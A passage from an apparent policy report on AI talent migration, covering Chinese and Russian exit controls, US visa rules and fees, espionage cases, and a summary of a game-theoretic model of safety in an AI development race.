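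Firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than firms with data-poor ones. *AI-tocracy* (2023), a related paper by the three economists and Andrew Kao, found that facial-recognition firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before. That increase also reflects the money and contacts that came with the contract, so the data can account for only part of it. The figure also measures the number of products, not their quality. The same paper found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, so repression helped fund the industry.

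This is good evidence that an authoritarian government can give its companies an advantage in a narrow field. But facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, because police and shopping centres want almost the same software, and street video is exactly the data it needs.

### Data for language models

A general language model learns mostly from text and code, much of which is on the public internet, where American companies can collect it too. Millions of hours of street video would add little. But governments hold other records that could help particular products, such as hospital files for medical software.

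Chinese language-model developers lack data for the later stages of training, which consists of difficult tasks with expert answers. The state has no archive of these. Liang told investors that high-quality labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, so cheap labour doesn't help. In one answer he said DeepSeek could not afford to label data on the American scale, but in another he said that money was not the obstacle and the work just needed time.

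He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on data labelling. If so, the data shortage is partly due to a lack of people. When skilled researchers emigrate, fewer are left to write and check the examples, and those who remain have less time for other work.

### How quickly China could repair each shortage

| Shortage | Remedy | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled data | More annotators and researchers' time | About a year, according to Liang |
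| Ordinary AI engineers | University and company training | Two to three years, according to Liang |
| Senior researchers | Experience on large projects, or returnees | Several years at least |
| Chinese-made advanced chips | New memory plants and better chip factories | Beyond 2030 |
| Foreign advanced chips | A change in American policy | Months |

The first two estimates are probably optimistic, because they come from a man who was trying to reassure investors. The estimate for Chinese-made chips is based on more evidence. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Data centres are also slow to build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) found that a data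 centre at Horinger takes about two years from the start of construction to full operation, and Epoch AI expects the site's capacity to rise only to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Buying chips is much faster. Most of DeepSeek's hardware reportedly arrived within two months. A US government decision could therefore give Chinese laboratories more computing power in a year than Huawei can, or take away much of what they rent.

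If China suddenly obtained the chips it lacks, it could not train senior researchers as fast. The quickest way to find people who know how to run very large training projects would be to persuade emigrants to come home.

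## How authoritarian governments keep specialists from leaving

A government that fears losing its specialists can make staying more attractive or impose exit controls, which bar citizens from leaving or require them to get permission first. Since 2022 Russia has mostly offered benefits, while China has increasingly required permission.

### Exit, voice and the closed border

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when a company, party or state serves them badly. They can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to go. Some rulers have welcomed this, and Hirschman noted that Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. But a ruler who closes the border to keep engineers in also keeps in critics who might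 otherwise have left.

East Germany lost more than 2.5 million people between 1949 and August 1961, many of them young and well trained. Its government first tried inducements, such as individual contracts that gave leading scientists and doctors better pay and university places for their children. Then it built the Berlin Wall, which stopped most of the loss of skills but also kept discontented people in the country, so the government let selected ones leave. Between 1963 and 1989 it released about 33,000 political prisoners in return for payments from West Germany.

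In East Germany, critics left and engineers stayed, which was close to ideal for its rulers. This broke down in 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria and East Germans began to escape that way. The sight of thousands leaving helped bring those who remained onto the streets. In a 1993 essay, Hirschman concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other that year, contrary to his earlier expectation.

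In August 1972, the Soviet Union decreed that emigrants with a higher education had to repay the state for it, which could cost several years' salary. Most of those affected were Jews who wanted to move to Israel. The payment might cover the cost of training an engineer, but the state still lost her work. The tax also damaged relations with the United States, where members of Congress responded by tying trade concessions to free emigration. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973.

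The Soviet authorities often refused specialists permission to emigrate, and then frequently lost the work of the people they had kept. In 1963 Alexander Lerner, a specialist in control systems, wrote a paper on pattern recognition with Vladimir Vapnik that was an early step towards the support vector machine, which became one of the most widely used methods in machine learning. Lerner applied to emigrate in 1971, lost his post and could not leave until 1988. Vapnik moved to the United States around 1990 and developed the method further at Bell Labs, so the Soviet Union got little benefit from either man's later career.

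### Russian benefits since 2022

Within days of invading Ukraine, Russia offered its IT industry a package of benefits. Young men at companies on the digital ministry's approved list could defer conscription if they had a suitable degree. The companies paid no profit tax until the end of 2024, and their staff could get subsidised mortgages at about 5%. These benefits gave programmers a reason to stay in their jobs as well as in the country, because anyone who left an approved company risked losing the deferment and the cheap loan.

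A deferment also keeps a man free to travel, because a law of April 2023 bars men from leaving Russia once the army has issued them a draft summons. The law applies to men in every occupation, and Russia has no general ban on emigration by IT specialists.

The deferments did not prevent the larger wave of departures in autumn 2022. They covered compulsory service for young men, but the call-up that September was for reservists, many of them older. Two days after announcing the call-up, the government exempted some IT staff from it, but employers had to submit their names. Programmers deciding whether to leave could not be sure that their employers would do this or that the army would respect the list.

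Around the start of 2023, Russia's parliament was debating how to bring emigrants back. According to The Bell, the proposals included guaranteed exemption from military service, free flights home and higher income tax for those who stayed abroad. Recruitment agencies and the IT workers The Bell interviewed had little confidence in them. Some legislators also wanted to restrict remote work from abroad, against the digital minister's advice. Since 2024 Russia has instead taxed people who work remotely for Russian companies at its ordinary rates, wherever they live. This raises revenue but gives emigrants little reason to return.

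Nobody appears to have measured how many programmers the benefits kept in Russia. Recruiters told The Bell that companies were finding it harder to hire, especially at middle and senior levels, so the benefits did not prevent a shortage. Draft exemptions did not make the emigrants in Kamalov's survey more willing to return, but a deferment may have persuaded others to stay. A fair test would compare programmers of the same age whose degrees did and did not qualify them for deferment.

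### Travel approvals in China

For years, China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Until recently, it did not usually restrict travel by staff of private companies, which employ most of its leading AI engineers.

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The same month, other reports claimed that key DeepSeek staff had had their passports taken. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* attributes this to the government, but reports that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, collected the documents. According to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, nobody had confirmed whether the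 order came from management or the state. A company might take passports on its own to protect trade secrets, so the DeepSeek reports are weak evidence of government policy.

The evidence for state control became stronger on 26 May 2026, when Bloomberg reported that government agencies were requiring selected AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad (ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba*, 2026). Previously, some engineers had to tell the authorities their travel plans but did not always need permission. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said officials now chose people for their importance to the country rather than their rank or employer. The sources did not know how many people were affected. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to questions.

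On 28 September Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary, adds that the requirement applied to certain people in AI and semiconductors and was not a complete travel ban, but that Beijing planned to add more names over time. It was unclear whether the families of all restricted staff needed permission.

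| Date | Measure | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Travel limits on state executives and sensitive scientists | Long-standing practice |
| March 2025 | Advice to AI leaders not to visit the United States | Press report |
| March 2025 | Collection of passports at DeepSeek | Press reports, which differ on who ordered it |
| May 2026 | Approval for trips by selected AI staff at private firms | Anonymous sources |
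| 1 July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad | Published rules |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Published rules |
| September 2026 | Approval for trips by some spouses and children | Anonymous sources |

Controls on families can work even when the specialist is free to travel. An engineer whose husband and children are in Hangzhou has a strong reason to come back from a meeting in California. The company keeps its foreign business, and the government runs less risk of losing her. The controls also make it harder for a family to move abroad first and have the engineer join them later.

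### The exit rules of September 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its new rules, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), on 31 July. Most of the 19 articles cover matters unrelated to technology, such as travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that handle immigration paperwork. The state news agency Xinhua's English summary, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), does not mention the technology clause.

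Article 4 of China's new exit and entry regulation sets out three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving. Two of them allow bans of six months to three years, one for people who have served administrative detention for fraud or illegal border crossing, and the other for people who have committed offences abroad that endanger national security or interests. On the third ground, the commerce ministry or another central government department may ban a citizen who has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger the security of China's industry or technology. A ban on this ground has no fixed time limit (Zhou 2026, *China's new exit and entry regulation*).

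Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must normally inform the person in writing of the facts, the reasons and how to challenge the decision. It can withhold this notice if the notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, argues in Aboluowang's *快逃！中共出境新规藏骇人之处* (2026) that people who do not know about a ban cannot realistically ask a court to review it.

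The published rules do not list restricted professions, require people to seek approval before a trip, or mention AI staff or their families. The approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore have another basis, perhaps unpublished instructions or an employer's own rules. The new rules make earlier stories about travel limits on AI researchers more plausible but do not confirm them, although Gao reportedly said that they do.

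The new rules also expand legal power less than some headlines suggested. China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already let central government departments bar anyone from leaving whose departure might harm national security or interests. The new rules explicitly link this power to technology. Officials from the agencies responsible told the *People's Daily* (2026) that some people had gone abroad and illegally transferred technology in ways that endangered China's industrial security.

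China's immigration agency denied that the rules would affect ordinary tourism, study or business. An unnamed professor at a Chinese police university says in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that a ban on technology grounds requires both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to security. This is a fair reading of the text, and under it officials cannot use the clause against an engineer merely because she is valuable.

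However, a breach may be easy to find. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, separate rules on investment abroad, in force since July, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, organising jobs there or training people across borders where this involves prohibited exports. A founder who moves a team of engineers to Singapore could break those rules and so meet the first condition for an exit ban. The exit rules leave open whether an engineer exports technology just by taking a foreign job and using what she knows.

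Much will depend on how officials apply these terms. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said outsiders would learn this only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

### Manus

The best-documented case so far began before the new rules. The American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore, for about $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese regulators summoned two Manus co-founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. The authorities then barred both from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

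In April China's economic planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By May Manus's founders were considering raising about $1 billion from outside investors to help buy the company back. They might then turn it into a Chinese joint venture and list it in Hong Kong. By late September Meta had begun to separate its operations and data from Manus's.

The authorities stopped Manus's founders from leaving China months before the September rules took effect, so they evidently did not need those rules to do it. The case also shows that China can still keep founders from leaving if they travel back after moving their company abroad. But it is weak evidence about ordinary researchers, because the authorities were investigating a particular sale. Bloomberg's sources may not have connected the wider travel approvals with Manus.

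It is also unclear how much talent China recovered. An order to cancel a sale can return a company's shares and software to its founders, but it cannot make engineers in Singapore move to Beijing, and some may prefer to find another employer.

### Gains and losses from exit controls

Most of the Chinese AI researchers who now work in America went there to study, long before any official would have considered them strategically important. Requiring senior staff to get approval before leaving the country does not stop students from going. It is better suited to preventing foreign companies from hiring people who already run important projects in China, which could still be valuable because these people take the longest to replace.

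The net effect of exit controls depends partly on how many emigrants they deter from returning. Suppose 20 senior researchers leave a country each year and another 20 return from abroad. Exit controls that prevent half of the departures keep ten people a year. If the controls also deter a quarter of the returnees, the net gain falls to five, and if they deter half, it falls to zero.

Suppose that only a quarter of returnees stay away, but that rumours prompt an extra 50 researchers to leave before the controls begin. At a gain of five people a year, the country needs ten years to replace those 50. The result is worse if the missing returnees would have brought back skills that nobody at home has.

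#### Deterring returnees

An emigrant who can leave again risks little by trying a job at home, because she can go back abroad if it goes badly. Exit controls take away that option. They matter most to the best researchers, who are the most likely to receive foreign offers and to be placed under them. Someone as senior as Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance in 2025, might now need permission for every trip abroad soon after arriving.

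Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done well at bringing talent home but that these moves might now be "one way journeys". This is a prediction, and no published count yet shows a fall in returns since May. Polish software developers, who can always leave again, return at a high rate. That is consistent with the argument that people are less likely to return if they can't leave again, but Poland differs from China in many other ways.

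The government could encourage specialists abroad to return by promising that they would be free to leave again. They might not believe the promise, since no independent court could enforce it. Higher pay could compensate them for the risk, at growing expense to the state or the employer. Nusca (2026) reports in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that Damien Ma of Carnegie China has argued that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

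#### Prompting people to leave early

People who expect a border to close have a reason to leave before it does, and East Germany is again the clearest example. About 30,000 people left in July 1961, the last full month before the Wall, nearly twice the monthly average for 1960. Not all of them left for fear of being shut in, since tension over Berlin was also rising.

So far, there are signs that people in China worry about losing the chance to leave. Gao advised people to leave while they still could. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, quotes a Beijing resident who described social media full of warnings about 15 September. Neither statement is evidence that AI researchers emigrated in unusual numbers.

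Because officials decide whom to restrict by the importance of their work, early-career engineers who join a leading laboratory and do well may lose the freedom to travel. Bloomberg warned that those with global ambitions might go abroad sooner as a result. Others might stay in China but avoid sensitive projects. The state would then keep them in the country without getting the work it most wants, a milder form of what happened to Lerner.

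#### What would count as evidence

| Possible effect | Evidence so far | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff stay who would have left | The two Manus founders, though for a special reason | Fewer moves abroad from affected firms than from similar firms without controls |
| Emigrants stop returning | Predictions by outside experts | A fall in returns to China in AI but not in unrestricted fields |
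| Young engineers leave sooner | Public anxiety and press warnings | More new graduates taking first jobs or doctorates abroad |
| Engineers avoid sensitive work | None | Leading laboratories having to pay more to recruit than other firms |

Researchers could collect much of this from career profiles and publications, as they did for earlier studies of emigration. Identifying the affected staff will be harder, because the government does not publish its list. Comparing whole companies would mix the few people who need approval with many who do not.

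Timing also makes the effect of the exit controls hard to measure. Bloomberg reported the first approvals only in May 2026, and moves since then may not show up in publications until 2027. American visa policy and Chinese salaries are also changing, so a rise or fall in returns will not by itself show what the controls did. A sudden change among senior AI staff in the months after May, without a similar change among chemists or physicists, would be much stronger evidence.

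## How immigration rules in destination countries redirect specialists

A refused visa can have the same effect as an exit ban if no other country admits the researcher. More often she has alternatives, because another country may take her or the foreign company that wanted her may hire her where she already lives. The restriction's effect on her home state depends on which of these happens.

### From student visa to permanent residence

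Foreign AI researchers in the United States typically arrive as students. To settle, they have to pass through several kinds of legal status.

| Step | What it allows | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Student visa (F-1) | A degree course | The consulate doubts that the applicant will go home, or sees a security risk |
| Optional Practical Training (OPT) | Up to three years' work after a technical degree | The graduate finds no suitable job in time |
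| H-1B visa | Up to six years' skilled work for a sponsoring employer | The employer loses the annual lottery |
| O-1 visa | Renewable work permission for people of "extraordinary ability" | The applicant has too few papers, prizes or other proof |
| Permanent residence (green card) | Work for any employer, with no end date | People born in China or India wait for years |

The H-1B lottery is the main risk for specialists who go into industry. Federal law generally provides 65,000 new visas a year and another 20,000 for holders of advanced American degrees, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026). The government announced on 18 July 2026 that it had enough petitions to fill both quotas for the coming fiscal year, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A rule that took effect in February 2026 gives well-paid jobs more chances in the draw, which should help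 AI engineers. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the quotas, so a university can hire a researcher whom a start-up lost because of the lottery.

The US O-1 visa has no quota. It suits researchers with well-cited papers, but an engineer who has spent five years on a company's unpublished models may struggle to prove her ability.

Changes to the H-1B visa are a blunt way to influence Chinese or Russian AI. In fiscal 2024, 71% of approved petitions were for people born in India, a democracy, and only about 12% were for people born in China.

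### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with certain H-1B petitions. The fee did not apply to people already in the United States who were changing status or extending their stay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). A start-up could therefore usually avoid the fee if it hired a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, but not if it hired a researcher directly from Moscow. But if the student went home while her petition was pending, her employer had to pay, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025).

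By 15 February 2026, the US government had received only 85 payments of the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, The American Bazaar reported. This count does not show how many people the fee kept out, because employers could hire someone already in the country or leave the post empty. Registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by 92%, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026), but such firms employ few AI researchers.

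Judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas is legal. A court in Washington upheld it in December 2025, and that case is on appeal, according to the National Law Review. In June 2026 a judge in Boston struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had not authorised (Michigan Public, *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump nevertheless extended the fee on 18 September until September 2027 (The White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2026). On 30 September a judge in California blocked both the original fee and the extension because the agencies had skipped the required public consultation. The government therefore cannot collect the fee unless it wins on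 appeal, and Brown Immigration Law expects the Boston case to continue into 2027.

The administration has proposed other fees through the ordinary rule-making process, which would remove the California judge's objection. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the quotas, including those for graduates of American universities. The department's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published in October, would add $70,000 for a graduate's first period of post-study work and $30,000 for any later one.

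If both proposals became final, the new fees for a graduate who used two periods of post-study work and then moved to an H-1B would total $203,265. OpenAI or Google could easily pay that for a strong researcher, but a small company might not, and a graduate without a rich employer would have little reason to stay. Unlike the 2025 fee, these charges would mostly affect people whom American universities had already trained.

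### Limits on Chinese students

President Trump issued Proclamation 10043 in May 2020, and President Biden kept it in force. It targets "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. It bars Chinese graduate students and exchange researchers, but not undergraduates, who have studied at, worked for, done research for or taken money from an organisation that supports the policy. By September 2020 the United States had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it (Reuters, *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals*, 2020).

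CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new Chinese graduate students in science and engineering each year, roughly a fifth of the usual intake. The American Council on Education told The PIE News that it understood that few graduate students were affected. CSET was estimating how many applicants had disqualifying links, and consulates may have refused far fewer. Students already in the United States can also be shut out if they travel home. The PIE News describes a doctoral student working on AI for transport who visited her family in China in her fifth year, was refused a visa to return, and had to continue her studies remotely.

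The proclamation may now apply to more people in AI. In June 2026 the Pentagon published an updated list of 188 "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba has sued to be removed. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that consulates may refuse student and exchange visas to people with links to a listed company. If they do, they will turn away people with experience at some of China's best AI laboratories, whose departure would be the greatest loss to China. China already makes some Alibaba staff seek approval before they travel, so both governments would be keeping the same people in China.

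Policy on other Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 the State Department promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but by August Trump was saying he would welcome 600,000 of them. Law360's *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students* reports that a new rule admitted students for fixed terms instead of the length of their course. The version proposed in 2025 capped stays at four years, less than most doctorates take. A judge suspended the rule on 14 September 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*. America's general travel ban covers neither China nor Russia.

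New international enrolment at American universities fell by 17% in the 2025–26 academic year, and graduate enrolment by 12%, according to federal data cited by AAU (2026), an association of research universities. These figures cover all countries and subjects, so the fall in AI students may have been larger or smaller.

### Where the work goes instead

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), by the Wharton economist Britta Glennon, provides the best evidence on what companies do when they cannot get visas. Glennon compared American multinationals that had relied heavily on H-1B visas with those that had not, before and after the annual quota fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She also used the 2007 and 2008 lotteries, which randomly decided which employers got the workers they had requested. Because a firm's luck is unrelated to its plans, the lotteries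 are a good test of whether losing a visa causes a firm to hire abroad.

Glennon found that for each skilled-worker visa the US government refused, multinationals hired about 0.4 people at their foreign subsidiaries, and the most international firms hired about 0.9. The new jobs were mainly in China, India and Canada, at firms that did a lot of research. The figures do not apply to small companies, which have no foreign subsidiaries. They also describe skilled workers in general rather than AI researchers.

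When an American company hires a researcher in China, China keeps part of the benefit, because she trains local colleagues, pays local taxes and can later move to a Chinese firm. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, for example, has trained many people who later joined Chinese companies.

Other rich countries also attract people frustrated by US immigration rules. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders, and applicants filled all the places within two days.

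*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2024) uses career histories to compare ethnically Chinese doctoral students in science and technology with other students as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who did come became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. The United States therefore lost some students because of the tensions, but not all of them stayed in or returned to China.

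#### The China Initiative

Suspicion can also drive out people who already have the right to stay. In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Prosecutors soon charged academics too, often for failing to declare links with Chinese institutions. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, after several of these cases had failed.

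*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li et al., 2023) used the addresses on scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States. About 900 of them left the country in 2010, and about 2,600 in 2021. The share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. In a survey of some 1,300 Chinese-origin professors, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving.

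These figures do not isolate the effect of the prosecutions, because departures were rising before 2018, Chinese universities were offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere. The survey is more direct evidence of fear, but many people who think about leaving never go.

Most Chinese graduates have nonetheless stayed in the United States. CSET's *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022) found that about 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and technology between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in early 2017, compared with 77% of all foreign graduates. Those figures predate the China Initiative and cover every technical field. The closest later evidence for AI comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, who found that 87% of their sample of established researchers were still at American institutions after six years.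 So far, restrictions and suspicion seem to have discouraged newcomers more than they have driven out AI researchers who had already settled.

### Attempts to recruit Russians

In April 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress to make it easier for Russian scientists to emigrate. The proposal would have let Russians with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field apply for permanent residence without an employer to sponsor them. The fields included AI, semiconductors and nuclear engineering. The measure would have lasted four years, and applicants would still have had to pass security checks.

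A 1992 US law let up to 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union immigrate without a job offer. In 2022, the Biden administration attached a similar proposal to a Ukraine aid bill, but Congress left it out and the rules did not change.

The need for an employer's sponsorship is a serious obstacle for someone who has fled at short notice. A programmer who has just arrived in Yerevan needs an American company to offer her a job and file a petition, and then she has to wait. Dropping the sponsorship requirement would have helped Russian emigrants, but they would still have needed a consulate. The American embassy in Moscow had stopped handling ordinary visas, and the State Department sent Russian applicants for permanent residence to Warsaw.

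In September 2022 European governments were making it harder for Russians to enter. The European Union suspended an agreement that had made short-stay visas cheaper and simpler for them. On 19 September Poland and the three Baltic states closed their borders to most Russians holding such visas, and Finland did the same at the end of the month. The nearest western routes out of Russia therefore closed just as the call-up of reservists set off the largest wave of emigration. In November 2025 the EU also stopped issuing multiple-entry visas to most Russians.

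The governments on Russia's border adopted these rules because they feared that Russian agents would enter with the emigrants, and because many of their voters objected to Russians taking holidays in Europe during the war. Border guards cannot easily tell a programmer avoiding the army from a saboteur. But specialists often travel to job interviews on short-stay visas, so rules aimed at tourists also affected recruitment, though they did not stop it altogether. Germany was still the second most common destination among the Russian developers whom Wachs tracked on GitHub, since people with a job offer could apply for long-stay work visas.

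In January 2026 the United States moved further from the 2022 proposal when the State Department announced it would pause immigrant visas for citizens of 75 countries, including Russia.

### Offers from China and the Gulf

China introduced the K visa, for young foreign scientists and engineers, on 1 October 2025. Applicants need a degree in science or technology from a recognised university, or a teaching or research post in those fields, but they do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. The Chinese government had published the decree in August, before the American fee began on 21 September, although many commentators called the visa a response to that fee.

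China's K visa is easier to get than an H-1B but offers less. The decree allows holders to take part in research exchanges and start businesses, but it does not clearly allow them to take an ordinary job, and it gives no route to permanent residence. Chinese graduates who were struggling to find work posted angry comments about the visa online. Most of the AI talent China could hope to attract is its own emigrants, who do not need the visa if they have kept their Chinese citizenship.

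The Gulf monarchies offer foreigners more. The United Arab Emirates grants scientists and programmers ten-year residence without an employer's sponsorship and charges no income tax. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which pays its students' fees and hired its president from Carnegie Mellon. Saudi Arabia has a residence scheme for exceptional talent and a well-funded research university.

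Russians can enter the Emirates without a visa, which helps explain why more Russian researchers have gone there since 2022. The Emirates can also buy advanced American chips that Russian laboratories cannot, so a researcher may accomplish more in Abu Dhabi than she could have in Moscow.

### Espionage, know-how and return

Governments that restrict entry worry mainly that some visitors will steal secrets, that others will take home methods they learned legally, and that foreign militaries will train their staff at the host country's universities. There are documented cases of each.

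Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Starting in 2022, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago on a student visa in 2013 and collected background information on engineers for a Chinese intelligence officer seeking recruits. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2023.

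People can also transfer what they know without breaking any law. No export rule covers a professor's judgement about which problems are worth working on, for example. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert, spent 28 years in the United States, where government agencies, including the Pentagon, helped fund his research. In 2020 he left the University of California, Los Angeles, to head a new AI institute in Beijing.

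The most organised transfers involve military scientists. Alex Joske's *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. Some hid that they worked for the military, and nearly all were expected to return to China.

Much less is known about how often ordinary students or researchers steal secrets. MIT Technology Review found 77 China Initiative cases in 2021, only about a quarter of which involved a charge of economic espionage. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. These numbers exclude undetected spying, but they do not support treating Chinese researchers in general as suspects.

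Opponents of restriction argue that excluding foreign specialists gives a rival country people it would otherwise have lost. The example they cite most often is Qian Xuesen. Whether the argument holds for a typical AI researcher depends on how many return home and how much they learn before they do.

### When admission would help the rival

Suppose a researcher who never leaves China contributes one unit of work to Chinese AI over her career. If an American university admits her, the training multiplies her productivity by m. She then spends a share r of her working life back in China, so China gets r × m units. Admission helps China on balance only if r × m is more than 1.

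In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 10% went back to China within six years. At that pace, about 41% would return within 30 years. Since many would return late, the group would spend only about 22% of its working years in China. The table shows the productivity gain that training would have to give researchers for China to break even. The last column assumes that half of the people America excludes settle in a third country instead of staying in China.

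| Share of working life back in China | Excluded researchers all stay in China | Half settle in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 5 times |
| 22% (recent pace of return) | 4.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 28% | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1 time |

According to The Economist, 28% of Chinese-trained authors with a foreign graduate degree were back in China in 2025. The figure is a share of people rather than working years, so it is only a rough guide.

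Nobody has measured the multiplier m. It was probably large for Qian, but it must be smaller now that China can teach most of the same skills at home. A value of 4.5 looks high for an average graduate today. It is more plausible for someone like Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, who directs hundreds of others, although he might have founded a strong company without his years in America.

The United States may care more about its lead over China than about China's total output. If American training multiplies a researcher's output by m, wherever she then works, and she spends a share r of her career back in China, America gains (1 − r) × m from admitting her and China's total changes by r × m − 1. Admitting her widens the American lead if r is below ½ + 1/(2m). That threshold is two thirds of her career for m = 3, and it stays above half however good the training is. At the recent rate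 of return and a multiplier of 4.5, China would break even and the United States would gain 3.5 units of work for each person it admitted.

The same calculation can include theft. With a multiplier of 2 and researchers returning at the recent pace, China loses the equivalent of 0.56 careers for each researcher admitted. If one in 1,000 steals secrets, each theft would have to be worth 560 careers to offset that loss. A typical stolen file is worth far less. A frontier laboratory's complete training methods might be worth much more, but few students ever get near them, and a company can protect them by controlling access.

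The result is very different for an officer whom the Chinese armed forces send abroad for two years and expect back. Her r is close to 1, so admitting her helps China if she learns anything useful. This is a good reason to refuse people who currently work for a military, but a much weaker reason to refuse a graduate who once interned at Alibaba and would probably have stayed in California.

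## Effects on the race between states

A country's lead in AI may affect how carefully it builds AI. A state far ahead has time to test a dangerous system before using it, while one with a rival close behind may feel it doesn't. If so, emigration from the trailing state to the leading one could make AI development safer, and returning emigrants could make it more dangerous.

### A model of speed and safety

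*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

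A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the trailing team, because that is the probability that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, so overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety at which it still wins, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

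The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the teams' capabilities and e is the enmity between them. It falls as the gap widens and rises with enmity. If the teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated the risk before each team's capability is drawn at random. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

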